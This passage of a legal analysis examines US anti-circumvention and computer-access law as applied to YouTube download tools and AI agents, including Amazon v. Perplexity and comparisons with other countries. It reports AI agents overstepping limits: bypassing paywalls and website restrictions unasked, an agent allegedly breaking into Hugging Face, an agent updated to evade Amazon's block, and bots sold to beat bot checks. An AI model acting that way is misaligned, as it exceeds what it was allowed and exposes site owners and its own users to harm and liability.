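2. A browser has to go through such a process before a YouTube video will play.
3. It does not matter that the process is free and effortless. The buyer of a film disc plays it without effort too, and courts treat the disc's encryption as an access control.
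4. It does not matter that the measure also stops copying, because one measure can be both kinds of lock. The encryption on film discs is both.
5. A tool that fetches the file without going through the authorised process has got past an access control.

Sony Music argued the fourth step against Udio, and good authority supports it. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), a case about a company that decrypted film discs, the Ninth Circuit concluded that a measure can control both access and use.

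*Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) reports a further argument from the RIAA, the record companies' trade group. The RIAA says that a stream gives the public a performance of the work, while the cipher guards "the 'work' itself", the fixed digital file. This is hard to reconcile with the Copyright Act, which calls an object in which a work is fixed a copy. Someone who has listened to a whole song on YouTube has already accessed the work and lacks only a copy of it.

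The argument from process is better because it does not depend on the file being the work. It succeeds even under NVIDIA's definition if nobody can see the pictures or hear the sounds without going through the cipher. The dispute therefore depends largely on how YouTube's player works.

### From Hattler to Yout

The defendants' best precedent is *Hattler v. Ashton*, which the federal court for the Central District of California decided on 20 April 2017. The court held that the ban on the act of circumvention should be read narrowly to exclude "technologies that permit access to copyrighted work, but restrict copying". If other judges adopted that reading, most of the YouTube suits would be at serious risk of failing.

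*Hattler* relied on *RealNetworks v. Streambox*, a 2000 ruling from Seattle that helps defendants less than they suggest. RealNetworks used two measures for streamed music and video. A "secret handshake" checked that the listener had a genuine RealPlayer, and a "copy switch" told the player whether it could save the file. The judge classed the handshake as an access control and the switch as a copy control, and temporarily stopped the sale of a program that imitated the handshake and ignored the switch. A free stream can therefore have an access control. *VidAngel* came four months after *Hattler* and binds the courts in California, although it concerned discs and did not overrule *Hattler* by name.

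A 2022 ruling on YouTube's cipher went against the company Yout. The RIAA had sent Google three notices in 2019 and 2020 accusing Yout of circumvention. Google dropped Yout from its search results, and PayPal closed Yout's account. Yout sued in October 2020 for a declaration that its service was lawful. It described the service as "time shifting", like recording a television programme to watch later, which the Supreme Court had held in 1984 was not infringement.

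Judge Underhill (2022) dismissed *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc* on 30 September 2022. He thought the television analogy was irrelevant to a dispute about circumvention. He reasoned that "controls access" is broader than "prevents access", and that YouTube restrains its users by giving them a play button but no download button. Yout had shown that anyone could download a video with the developer tools built into the Chrome browser. Underhill replied that an ordinary user does not do this in the ordinary course, and called those tools a "side door". He also rejected Yout's claim that copyright owners must install the protection themselves, because the statute does not specify who must install it.

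Underhill distinguished the rulings on borrowed passwords by finding that Yout changed the information YouTube gave it. In Yout's instructions, the user edits the two numbers after the word "range" in the file's address so that the first becomes zero, and the whole video then appears. Underhill inferred that these numbers were the signature value, which seems doubtful. They look more like markers for the part of the file to send, which would explain why starting from zero produces the whole video. If so, editing them does not defeat a lock, and an important part of his reasoning on circumvention fails.

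Udio (2025) pointed to a second weakness when it told the New York court that Underhill had not addressed the distinction between access and copy controls. He described both categories, but then treated a restraint on downloading as a restraint on access to "downloadable files", which assumes the answer to the disputed question.

Yout appealed, and the Second Circuit heard argument on 5 February 2024, when one judge remarked on the "big stakes", according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*. Suno and Udio filed a brief supporting Yout's position on copy controls in October 2025. In its response, Yout (2025) argued that "YouTube employs no access controls". The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

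Yout also cited a July 2025 ruling in which a court rejected a newspaper publisher's claim against the news aggregator NewsBreak. The aggregator's bots had stripped out the code for a paywall, but the publisher's server had already sent them the full article. The ruling helps a downloader only if YouTube sends the file just as freely, which the labels deny.

### The 2026 rulings

*Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute over reaction videos in the Northern District of California, also concerned the rolling cipher. Christopher Cordova, who runs the YouTube channel Denver Metro Audits, accused Jonathan Huneault, of the channel Frauditor Troll, of ripping his footage. On 23 January, Judge DeMarchi ruled that the allegations about the cipher were sufficient even though the public could watch the videos freely.

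McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, objected that almost everything on the modern web reaches readers partly through encrypted addresses and changing tokens. If these count as access controls, much ordinary data collection becomes circumvention. McCarthy also faulted DeMarchi for not asking what would stop a plaintiff from turning any "technology speed bump" into a federal claim. The worry is serious, but DeMarchi could not adopt the limit he admires most, the Federal Circuit's requirement of a link to infringement, because *MDY* binds her court.

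In New York, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused on 15 April to dismiss Sony Music's claim against Udio. The two sides had argued over whether YouTube's cipher resembles the encryption on film discs. Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, did not decide this because the complaint did not explain YouTube's measures well enough to classify them, but he found it plausible that they regulated access. This is generous to Sony, since a gap in a complaint would usually count against the plaintiff. Hellerstein told Udio that it could renew its arguments once there was evidence.

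Judge Dennis Saylor gave the fullest reasoning on 18 August in Massachusetts, when he allowed the record companies to add a circumvention claim against Suno. He drew three principles from earlier cases. A measure can control access even though some people have an authorised way in. It does not control access if another route to the work is open, as in the Lexmark printer case. And a person who uses the authorised process without permission has not circumvented the measure, as in the Berkshire case, which involved a borrowed password.

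Suno argued that YouTube leaves its recordings open to everyone, so *Lexmark* applied. Saylor answered that *Lexmark* applies only if there is a route that avoids the measure, and nobody had suggested one. He contrasted Suno's case with a 2020 Fifth Circuit case in which a company had protected its drilling database with a USB key, but anyone could open the database with another program. According to the labels, YouTube's player is the only authorised way to reach a recording on the site, and Saylor thought it reasonable to infer that the player has to decrypt the hidden address before it can play anything.

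Suno also argued that the film-disc cases were different because a disc's encryption really keeps people out. Saylor replied that on this view the encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. That seems right, and it is the best answer so far to the claim that something free to watch cannot have an access control. But his ruling depends on the inference about the player, which evidence could disprove.

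Creators suing makers of AI video generators have since had similar results. In August a federal judge ruled that Snap must face their claims, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). In early October a California judge ruled against TikTok's owner ByteDance, which had argued that the creators lacked standing. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reported that the judge found it plausible both that they had suffered harm and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. The same three plaintiffs, Ted Entertainment, Matt Fisher and Golfholics, also sued Apple in San Francisco, and MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reported on 12 October that their claim could go ahead.

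In November a New York judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway AI, finding the allegations sufficient for now (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). No reported ruling on a YouTube claim in 2026 has gone the other way, though NVIDIA's case could. By NVIDIA's account, the complaint against it relies on YouTube's changes to its software interfaces, its blocking of busy IP addresses and its terms of service, and does not allege encryption. These measures are much weaker protections than encryption would be. NVIDIA's motion was due for a hearing in May, but no decision appears to have been reported.

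### The takedown of youtube-dl

The dispute over whether YouTube's cipher controls access or copying matters far less to people who supply download tools, because the tool ban covers both kinds of lock. If the cipher only controls copying, Suno did not violate the act ban by getting past it, but whoever offered Suno the tool might still have violated section 1201(b).

youtube-dl, which Yout also used, is a free program that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites. In October 2020 the RIAA sent a notice to GitHub, the website where programmers published the code, asserting that the program violated the tool ban. The notice pointed out that the program's own test files named songs by well-known artists. This was the RIAA's best evidence, since the tool ban turns partly on what a program's makers designed it for and how they market it. GitHub took the program down.

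In November, EFF lawyer Mitchell Stoltz replied on the programmers' behalf. In a letter that Underhill later quoted, he argued that youtube-dl "stands in place of a Web browser" and does much the same job. The programmers removed the tests that named the songs, and GitHub restored the code on 16 November. GitHub pointed to lawful uses such as fact-checking by journalists, and promised $1 million towards defending other developers.

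No judge ruled on whether the program was lawful. If Stoltz's argument is correct, it protects the toolmaker under both halves of the tool ban, because a program that only does what a browser does has not bypassed anything. A Virginia ruling before Underhill's, against another service that used youtube-dl, is weak evidence against this argument. The court found that YouTube puts "technological obstacles" in the way of downloads, but this was a default judgment, so nobody argued the other side.

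The episode also shows how much effect a notice can have without a court order. GitHub reversed itself after three and a half weeks, but that case involved a popular program backed by a well-known legal group. Google still had not restored Yout to its search results when Underhill ruled, nearly three years after the first notice.

### What the courts still have to find out

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could amount to a violation. Both judges in the music cases said they could not classify the cipher without evidence. Saylor added that he did not know whether youtube-dl and yt-dlp decipher the address with a key that YouTube issues, avoid the cipher altogether, or do something in between.

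| What the evidence might show | Result under the act ban |
|---|---|
| Videos play without using the cipher, which only obstructs downloading | The cipher is a copy control. Downloading does not violate the ban, and the owner has to prove infringement. |
| Videos play only through the cipher, and the tool avoids it | The cipher is an access control and the downloader has probably circumvented it. |
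| Videos play only through the cipher, and the tool solves it as a browser would | The cipher is an access control, but whether the downloader circumvented it is disputed. |

The third possibility is difficult for both sides. The claim that the cipher controls access is stronger the more closely playing a video depends on it. But if a download tool runs the same steps as the player, the defendant can argue that it used the access control rather than circumventing it, as Berkshire did with a genuine password. The labels would cite *VidAngel*, where the Ninth Circuit held that only authorised players had been given the keys to the discs. They would then have to show that YouTube authorises only some software to solve the cipher, even though it sends the means of solving it to any browser that requests the video.

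Some defendants also dispute that they downloaded the plaintiffs' videos. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reported that Amazon asked a Seattle court in June to dismiss a suit over its video model Nova Reel. Amazon called the allegations "entirely speculative" because the creators had not tied the company to particular datasets. The rulings also don't settle whether every download is a separate act for damages. Under the creators' way of counting, a company that downloaded the same video five times because its connection kept failing would be liable for five acts.

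The Second Circuit's decision in Yout's appeal will bind the New York judges in the Udio and Runway cases, and Hellerstein has said that the parties may raise it. Judges in California and Massachusetts will be free to disagree. The Second Circuit could also avoid the main question by holding that Underhill should not have dismissed the case on the complaint alone. The case would then need evidence from YouTube's engineers about how the player works.

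## Who is responsible when an AI agent gets past a barrier

In the YouTube suits, the companies accused of downloading the videos are the ones that wanted them. An AI agent, a system that browses, buys or runs code to carry out a task, can divide these roles among several parties. A user says what she wants, a company runs the model that chooses each step, and another business may supply the software that gets past a barrier.

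An AI agent cannot be a defendant, because Section 1201 binds only a "person", which can be a company but not software. If an agent gets past a lock, a court can hold liable only a human or company that did it or supplied the means.

| Party | Example | Ban that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who sets the task | A shopper who tells an agent to reorder printer ink | Act ban |
| The operator, which runs the agent | Perplexity, for its shopping agent | Act ban if it did the circumventing, tool ban if it supplied the means |
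| The toolmaker, whose product gets past the barrier | SerpApi, for its search service | Tool ban |

In the summer of 2026, Perplexity was an operator in one dispute and a user in another, and two courts reached opposite results for it within four days of each other.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the appeals court's description of how the Assistant shops, which involves four steps.

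1. The user tells the Assistant what to find or buy on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for moving around the site.
4. Her browser carries them out, so the requests reach Amazon from her computer.

Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a browser, and that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

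According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself with a user-agent string, the text that identifies visiting software to a website. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it.

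In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification. It also said that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon made more commercial complaints too, such as that Comet did not offer to add items to a shopper's existing delivery.

Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and California's computer crime law. It did not sue under section 1201, although an update designed to get around a barrier is much closer to what that section forbids than the agent's shopping is.

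### The injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the case is decided. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it access, even if Amazon's customers had allowed it.

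An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), gave her good support. A company used logins that Facebook users had willingly shared with it, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that nobody had applied that rule to AI agents before.

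The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start. At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one way to see the facts was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, he added that much of the case depended on the proper analogy.

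### Why the user "accessed" Amazon

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. A plaintiff suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded authorised access, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the three judges, found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

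The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read that word to mean a person or a company. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Under the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision, accessing a computer means entering it. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers had not contacted Amazon's. The user's computer had made that contact, so the user had entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help.

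This let the judges distinguish *Power Ventures* without overruling it. Power Ventures had directly caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers and had focused on authorisation. The judges also considered a 2022 trial court ruling about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant was more active than the extension, but neither company's own servers accessed the website's servers.

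The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason as its CFAA claim. The state law defines access more broadly and covers a person who causes it, but the judges thought the user was still the one causing it.

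The user and Perplexity were both persons who directed the Assistant, so calling it a tool does not settle whose act it was. The route of the connection alone does not settle it either. If a hacker takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to enter a bank's system, most people would say that the hacker accessed the bank, though the laptop made the connection. Comet's user differs from the laptop's owner because she asked for the purchase. The ruling is therefore most convincing when an agent does what its user told it to, and less so when the agent strays.

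### What the court left open

Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." He limited the decision to access under the CFAA and its California counterpart, based on the evidence so far. Cooley's lawyers think an operator could still be liable if its agent has more autonomy or if the operator's servers contact a website directly. The judges left tort claims open and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

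The judges also didn't decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a website's refusal, because they did not reach the question of authorisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling but warned that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet". In comments added to the post, the law professor Eric Goldman noted that if Perplexity is not the one entering Amazon, Amazon may pursue the users who are. A customer with her own account is probably safe under the CFAA, since she is entitled to enter it, but she has agreed to Amazon's terms and can be sued for breaking them.

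Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability" to set terms for powerful agents entering their secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry association supported the request, complaining that the judges had not credited evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

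Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon can prove that they did, the fact that decided the appeal will no longer hold.

Amazon has also begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who send Muse to the store now see a notice that using an unauthorised agent breaches the Conditions of Use they accepted. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon is relying on contract law here, which the ruling did not affect.

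### The opposite result for Perplexity in New York

Four days before the Ninth Circuit ruled, Judge Engelmayer had refused to dismiss Reddit's section 1201 claim that Perplexity had used SerpApi's service to get past SearchGuard.

Perplexity argued that it had merely bought scraped data, and that the ban on the act of circumvention does not cover people who only help with or benefit from someone else's circumvention. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported that Perplexity objected to the "remarkable" number of steps between the company and the alleged wrong.

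Engelmayer found that Reddit had plausibly accused Perplexity of direct circumvention. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, Perplexity allegedly set the parameters for the circumvention and ran the queries itself. Engelmayer read section 1201(a)(2) as covering businesses like SerpApi that make circumvention tools, and the ban on the act of circumvention as covering those that use them. He also let Reddit pursue a state-law conspiracy claim, based on an alleged agreement between the two companies to circumvent.

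### Whether the two rulings can be reconciled

The difference is partly procedural, because Engelmayer had to assume that Reddit's allegations were true, whereas Amazon needed evidence that it would probably win. The statutes also differ. Accessing a computer means entering it, but a person can "avoid" or "bypass" a lock without her own machine connecting to the server behind it.

The two rulings are also more consistent than their results suggest, because each treated the tool's user as the one who acted. In the Amazon case the user was a shopper using Perplexity's Assistant, and in the Reddit case it was Perplexity, using SerpApi's service.

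On that reading, Perplexity's win in the Ninth Circuit would not protect it from a section 1201 claim over the Assistant. The CFAA has no general ban on supplying tools, so the claim against Perplexity largely failed once the judges decided that the shopper had accessed Amazon. Section 1201 does ban supplying tools for circumvention. If Amazon could show that its August 2025 barrier controlled access to copyrighted works, it could argue that Perplexity's update was a component designed primarily to get past that barrier, whoever was shopping at the time.

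Goldman raised a similar point about *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, the 2007 case over software that got past a ticket site's CAPTCHA. As he understood it, RMG supplied its program to ticket brokers, who ran it with some continuing help from RMG. He asked whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would now leave Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers. It might under the CFAA, but not under section 1201, which makes supplying the program unlawful in itself.

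The fit is not perfect. Perplexity's servers also chose the Assistant's steps on Amazon, which seems a lot like setting the parameters. In the Reddit case, members of the public typed the questions that led Perplexity to search. If the person who makes a request is always the one who acts, those people circumvented SearchGuard, which would be absurd.

A better test may be who decided to go to the site. Comet's shopper chose Amazon, while someone who asks Perplexity about back pain doesn't know it will look for Reddit posts through Google. Neither court adopted this test. Goldman expects judges to examine closely what each operator does for its users and hold it responsible once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He also expects inconsistent results and high legal bills.

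### Intent

During argument in the Amazon case, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The question arose because the CFAA covers only a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer. The law firm Shumaker notes that any statute based on what a person knows or intends may raise the same difficulty, since a court must decide whose knowledge counts when a machine acts.

Section 1201's civil ban on circumvention does not mention a mental state, so a copyright owner does not have to prove that the defendant meant to get past a lock or knew there was one. One could argue that verbs like "avoid" and "bypass" imply some purpose, but the definition does not explicitly require one.

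Ordinary copyright infringement works in much the same way, but judges have limited it by requiring that the defendant be the one who made the copy. In *Cablevision*, a case Goldman teaches, a cable company stored television recordings on its own equipment, and the court held that the customers who pressed the button had made the copies. The act ban needs a similar limit on who counts as having circumvented when an agent gets past a barrier, because it has no intent requirement to protect people who didn't know what their agent was doing.

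Knowledge does affect damages, because a court can reduce or waive them for an innocent violator. A shopper who never saw the bot check has a good case for this, while an operator that had received a letter like Amazon's would have a poor one. The court can still order either of them to stop.

The tool ban depends more on purpose, because its tests concern a product's design and marketing. Criminal liability requires the most, both wilfulness and a motive of gain. A company that charges for its agent would probably meet the gain requirement, but it can be wilful only through its people, for example if a manager reads that the agent is breaking locks and leaves it running. ElcomSoft's acquittal shows that wilfulness can be hard to prove even when the product's whole purpose is to defeat a lock.

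### Damages at machine speed

The minimum damages of $200 per act of circumvention are modest for one person breaking one lock. SerpApi, defending its collection of Google's search results, calculated that the minimum would total $7.06 trillion, which implies 35.3 billion acts. A person breaking one lock every second would need more than 1,100 years to reach that number.

The figure is correct if every query is a separate act, though SerpApi wanted it to look absurd to support its argument that Congress cannot have meant the law to cover automated searching. The statute lets a court go below the minimum only for innocent violators, but the Constitution probably also limits the total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company had made about 1.85 million unlawful robocalls, and the $500 minimum per call produced an award of $925 million. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to reconsider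 whether so large a total was constitutional.

The damages a defendant owes depend on whether the user or the operator is treated as the one circumventing. Suppose a million people each use an agent that passes one protected bot check for them every week. If the users are circumventing, each owes at least $10,400 for a year, and few websites would sue their own customers one by one for that. If the operator is circumventing, it owes at least $200 million a week. The count could differ again under the tool ban, where statutory damages can be calculated per product, per offer or per performance of a service.

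### A bot check in the user's own account

The four cases below apply the law to invented facts. No court has decided them, and each depends on points that judges dispute.

A shopper tells an agent to log in to her account at a stationery shop and reorder printer ink. The shop checks for bots, and the agent passes the check by posing as a human. The shop's photographs and descriptions are probably copyrighted, and a check that withholds the page until the visitor passes may well be an access control. Logging in with her own password is not circumvention, but posing as a human to get past the bot check can be. In the Second and Ninth Circuits, her right to see the page does not give her a right to get past the check.

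Under the closest precedent, the World of Warcraft case, the shopper may have violated the act ban by buying ink. Under the reasoning in *Amazon*, any violation would be hers, not the agent operator's. The tool ban could still apply to the operator, but a general shopping agent probably falls outside it unless the company designed or advertised it to get past such checks.

A shopper whose agent gets past a shop's barrier to buy something is not liable under the Federal Circuit's rule, because she has infringed no copyright. The shop would also have trouble showing harm, because it made a sale, though it might complain of lost advertising or, as Amazon does about Muse, that the agent ignores its personalised recommendations. A judge could reduce her damages to nothing if she had no reason to know she was breaking the law. The shop is much more likely to close her account than to sue her.

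### Firmware decrypted for a researcher

If the researcher with the smart lock has an agent decrypt the firmware for her, she is the obvious person to hold responsible for the circumvention, because she chose the device and gave the order. The exemption for security research can still protect her, since its conditions don't require her to do the work by hand.

The agent creates some risks that a careful person would avoid. It probably writes a program to decrypt the firmware, and the exemption does not lift the tool ban. If the agent saves its work to a public code library, as programming agents often do when their users allow it, the researcher may have published a circumvention tool. The agent might also probe the manufacturer's servers, which the exemption does not cover without permission. The researcher should therefore set limits before the agent starts and keep a record of them as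 evidence of good faith.

The AI company's position depends partly on where the agent runs. If it runs on the researcher's laptop, the company looks like the supplier of a general tool with many lawful uses. If the agent decrypts the firmware on the company's own computers, the manufacturer could say that the company did the circumventing. The company would answer that it acted only for her research, and the exemption covers circumvention done solely for such research. Its position would be much weaker if it sold firmware decryption as a service to anyone who asked, because the tool ban covers services.

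### A restriction nobody told the agent to get around

A user might ask an agent to find a sales figure in a paywalled trade report, and the agent might bypass the paywall without asking her. Agents have already behaved in similar ways outside section 1201. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction when they should have stopped.

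The fact that nobody told the agent to get past the paywall is not a defence in itself, because the ban on the act of circumvention does not require intent. But someone must still have circumvented the paywall. The user asked for a figure that she might have expected the agent to find on a public page. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is weakest here, because she did not direct the act of circumvention. The operator has more control over how its agent responds to a barrier, and the court left open the possibility that greater agent autonomy could change the result.

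When a company runs its own agent for its own purposes, as Anthropic did, there is no separate user to hold responsible. The company could argue that no person circumvented anything and that section 1201 does not punish carelessness. A judge might well reject that argument, since it would let a business escape the ban by not watching its agents. The provision on innocent violators would fit a first incident reasonably well, but it would fit less well once a company has caught its agent getting past a barrier, because the company then has reason to expect it again.

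Many of these incidents would fall outside section 1201 no matter who was responsible, because the restriction protected a form, an account or a computer rather than a copyrighted work. Some of the websites in Anthropic's disclosure belonged to US government agencies, and works that federal employees write as part of their job have no copyright in the United States.

Other laws may fit these cases better than anti-circumvention laws. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This allegation is about what the company should have done beforehand, so it does not require treating each of the agent's acts as the company's own.

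### An agent sold as able to beat bot checks

The easiest of the four cases is a firm advertising an agent that "gets through any bot check", because marketing alone can bring an ordinary product under the tool ban, as it did with Glider, the World of Warcraft bot.

The firm cannot shift responsibility to its customers, because the ban applies to offering the tool. Its customers may also be liable, under the ban on circumvention itself. If the agent runs on the firm's own servers, the firm may also be circumventing directly, as Reddit alleges Perplexity did. Because the firm charges money and its advertisement shows what it knew, prosecutors would start with a stronger case than in the other three.

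A plaintiff must still establish every other element of a section 1201 claim, including that the copyright owner authorized the bot check, which Google has twice failed to allege adequately.

The result is harsher if the firm sells the agent to blind people who cannot solve visual puzzles. The firm has a good purpose, but it is still marketing the agent as a way past bot checks, and section 1201 has no permanent exception for accessibility tools. The exemptions granted every three years could protect only the customers. The firm's best defence would be that it sells a way to complete the check, not defeat it, much as Berkshire entered a real password. That defence would be stronger if websites let such agents identify themselves and then admitted them.

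## How other countries write the ban

A shopper whose agent gets past a bot check without telling her may have violated the act ban in the United States, because section 1201 applies regardless of what she knew. In the European Union she would probably not be liable, since the ban covers only people who know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are circumventing. In India, her liability would depend on whether she intended to infringe copyright, and New Zealand does not yet ban the act of circumvention. All four belong to the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, which sets a goal and leaves members to write the rules.

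### What the treaty demands

Article 11, as published by the Hellenic Copyright Organization, covers only measures that restrict acts which neither the authors nor the law allows. It requires "adequate" protection and "effective" remedies but does not define those terms, mention tools, set penalties or list exceptions. Its reference to acts "permitted by law" helps countries that want a narrow ban. If copying thirty seconds of a film for a review is lawful, a country can argue that it need not ban the critic from breaking a lock to do so. A studio would answer that the same lock also stops pirates, so the treaty still requires countries to protect it.

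New Zealand and India both joined the treaty with laws much narrower than section 1201. Their membership is only weak evidence that those laws comply, because the treaty has no tribunal to test them.

| | Is the act banned? | Must there be a link to infringement? | What research is excepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Yes, for access controls | Appeals courts disagree | Encryption research, authorised security testing, and a temporary exemption for security research |
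| **Canada** | Yes, for access controls | No | Encryption research, and security testing with the consent of the computer's owner or administrator |
| **European Union** | Yes, for access and copy controls, if the person knew or should have known | Indirectly, through a proportionality test | Cryptography research, with separate rules for software |
| **United Kingdom** | Yes, on the same condition, but not for computer programs | Only for tools aimed at computer programs | Cryptography research that does not harm the copyright owner |
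| **New Zealand** | Not yet | Yes, for suppliers of tools | Encryption research, and any use that copyright law permits |
| **India** | Yes, if the person intends to infringe | Yes | Encryption research, authorised security testing, and any purpose the Copyright Act does not expressly prohibit |

### What US trade agreements add

The United States has used trade agreements to ask for more than the treaty does, including agreements with Singapore, Chile and Australia in the early 2000s. The agreement with Canada and Mexico (USMCA), in force since 2020, has some of the most detailed terms. Article 20.66, in the text from the International Trade Administration (2023), requires each country to

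- ban the circumvention of access controls, and the supply of tools for circumventing either kind of lock, using the same three tests as section 1201
- make a violation "a separate cause of action, independent of any infringement"
- provide criminal penalties for people who act wilfully and for gain
- limit its exceptions to eight kinds.

Seven of the eight exceptions match the permanent ones in US law, including reverse engineering, encryption research and authorised security testing. The eighth, which resembles the US triennial rulemaking, lets a country add exceptions for noninfringing uses of a particular class of works if "substantial evidence" shows that the ban harms those uses. As in the United States, these added exceptions apply only to the ban on the act of circumvention and leave the ban on tools in place.

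A law like India's, which makes liability depend on an intention to infringe, would probably breach the agreement. Even the Federal Circuit's rule in *Chamberlain* fits uneasily with the agreement's requirement that the claim be "independent" of infringement. But the agreement is less strict than section 1201 in other respects. It requires liability only for people who knew, or had reason to know, that they were circumventing. A footnote adds that a lock people can usually circumvent by accident is not "effective".

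*International Intellectual Property after the New NAFTA*, a paper from a Canadian think tank, concluded that the agreement restricts exceptions far more than the WIPO treaties or any other agreement. Another footnote in the agreement softens this by letting a country that already had a compliant ban keep its existing exceptions. Mexico had to write new rules, and the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales complained that they brought steep fines and a risk of prison without proper safeguards for legitimate circumvention. IIPA (2025), a coalition of US copyright trade associations, wants more from Canada and Mexico, arguing that both had "failed to fully meet" their copyright duties under the agreement.

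### Canada's exceptions for repair and compatibility

Canada has banned circumventing access controls and supplying tools for doing so since 2012. In 2017 its Federal Court ordered a company that sold devices for playing copied Nintendo games to pay C$11.7 million in statutory damages, or C$20,000 for each of 585 games. The court calculated damages per work, whereas US law calculates them per act. Canadian law also rules out statutory damages against an individual who circumvents only for her own private purposes, so the woman who decrypts her own film disc faces much less legal risk there.

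Two amendments became law in November 2024. One lets people circumvent a lock to diagnose, maintain or repair a product. The other widens an exception for making computer programs work together, so that it also covers making a device work with other devices and parts. A farmer can now get past the lock on her tractor's software to find out why the engine will not start, but the repair amendment does not let anyone sell her a program that does this.

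USMCA may help explain that gap. Repair is not on its list of permitted exceptions, so the new repair exception probably has to rely on the clause for extra exceptions, which cannot cover tools. The agreement does allow tools for reverse engineering aimed at compatibility, which is on the list. A Canadian government that legalised repair tools would therefore risk a trade dispute, even though the WIPO treaty leaves it free to do so.

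### The European Union

EU countries write their own copyright laws, but a 2001 directive sets out what those laws must achieve. Article 6 of the directive (published on EUR-Lex) protects any technology designed to prevent or restrict acts that the copyright owner has not authorised. That includes copy controls as well as access controls, whereas section 1201's ban on the act of circumvention covers only access controls. The argument in the American YouTube cases, that a lock which only stops copying falls outside that ban, would therefore be of little use in Europe.

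The US exemptions let some people break the lock. Article 6(4) of the directive instead requires governments to make sure that copyright owners give certain users a way to do what an exception allows, if the owners do not do so voluntarily. Those users include libraries, teachers, scientific researchers and people with disabilities. A blind reader with a locked electronic book can get help under this rule, but it doesn't entitle her to decrypt the book herself.

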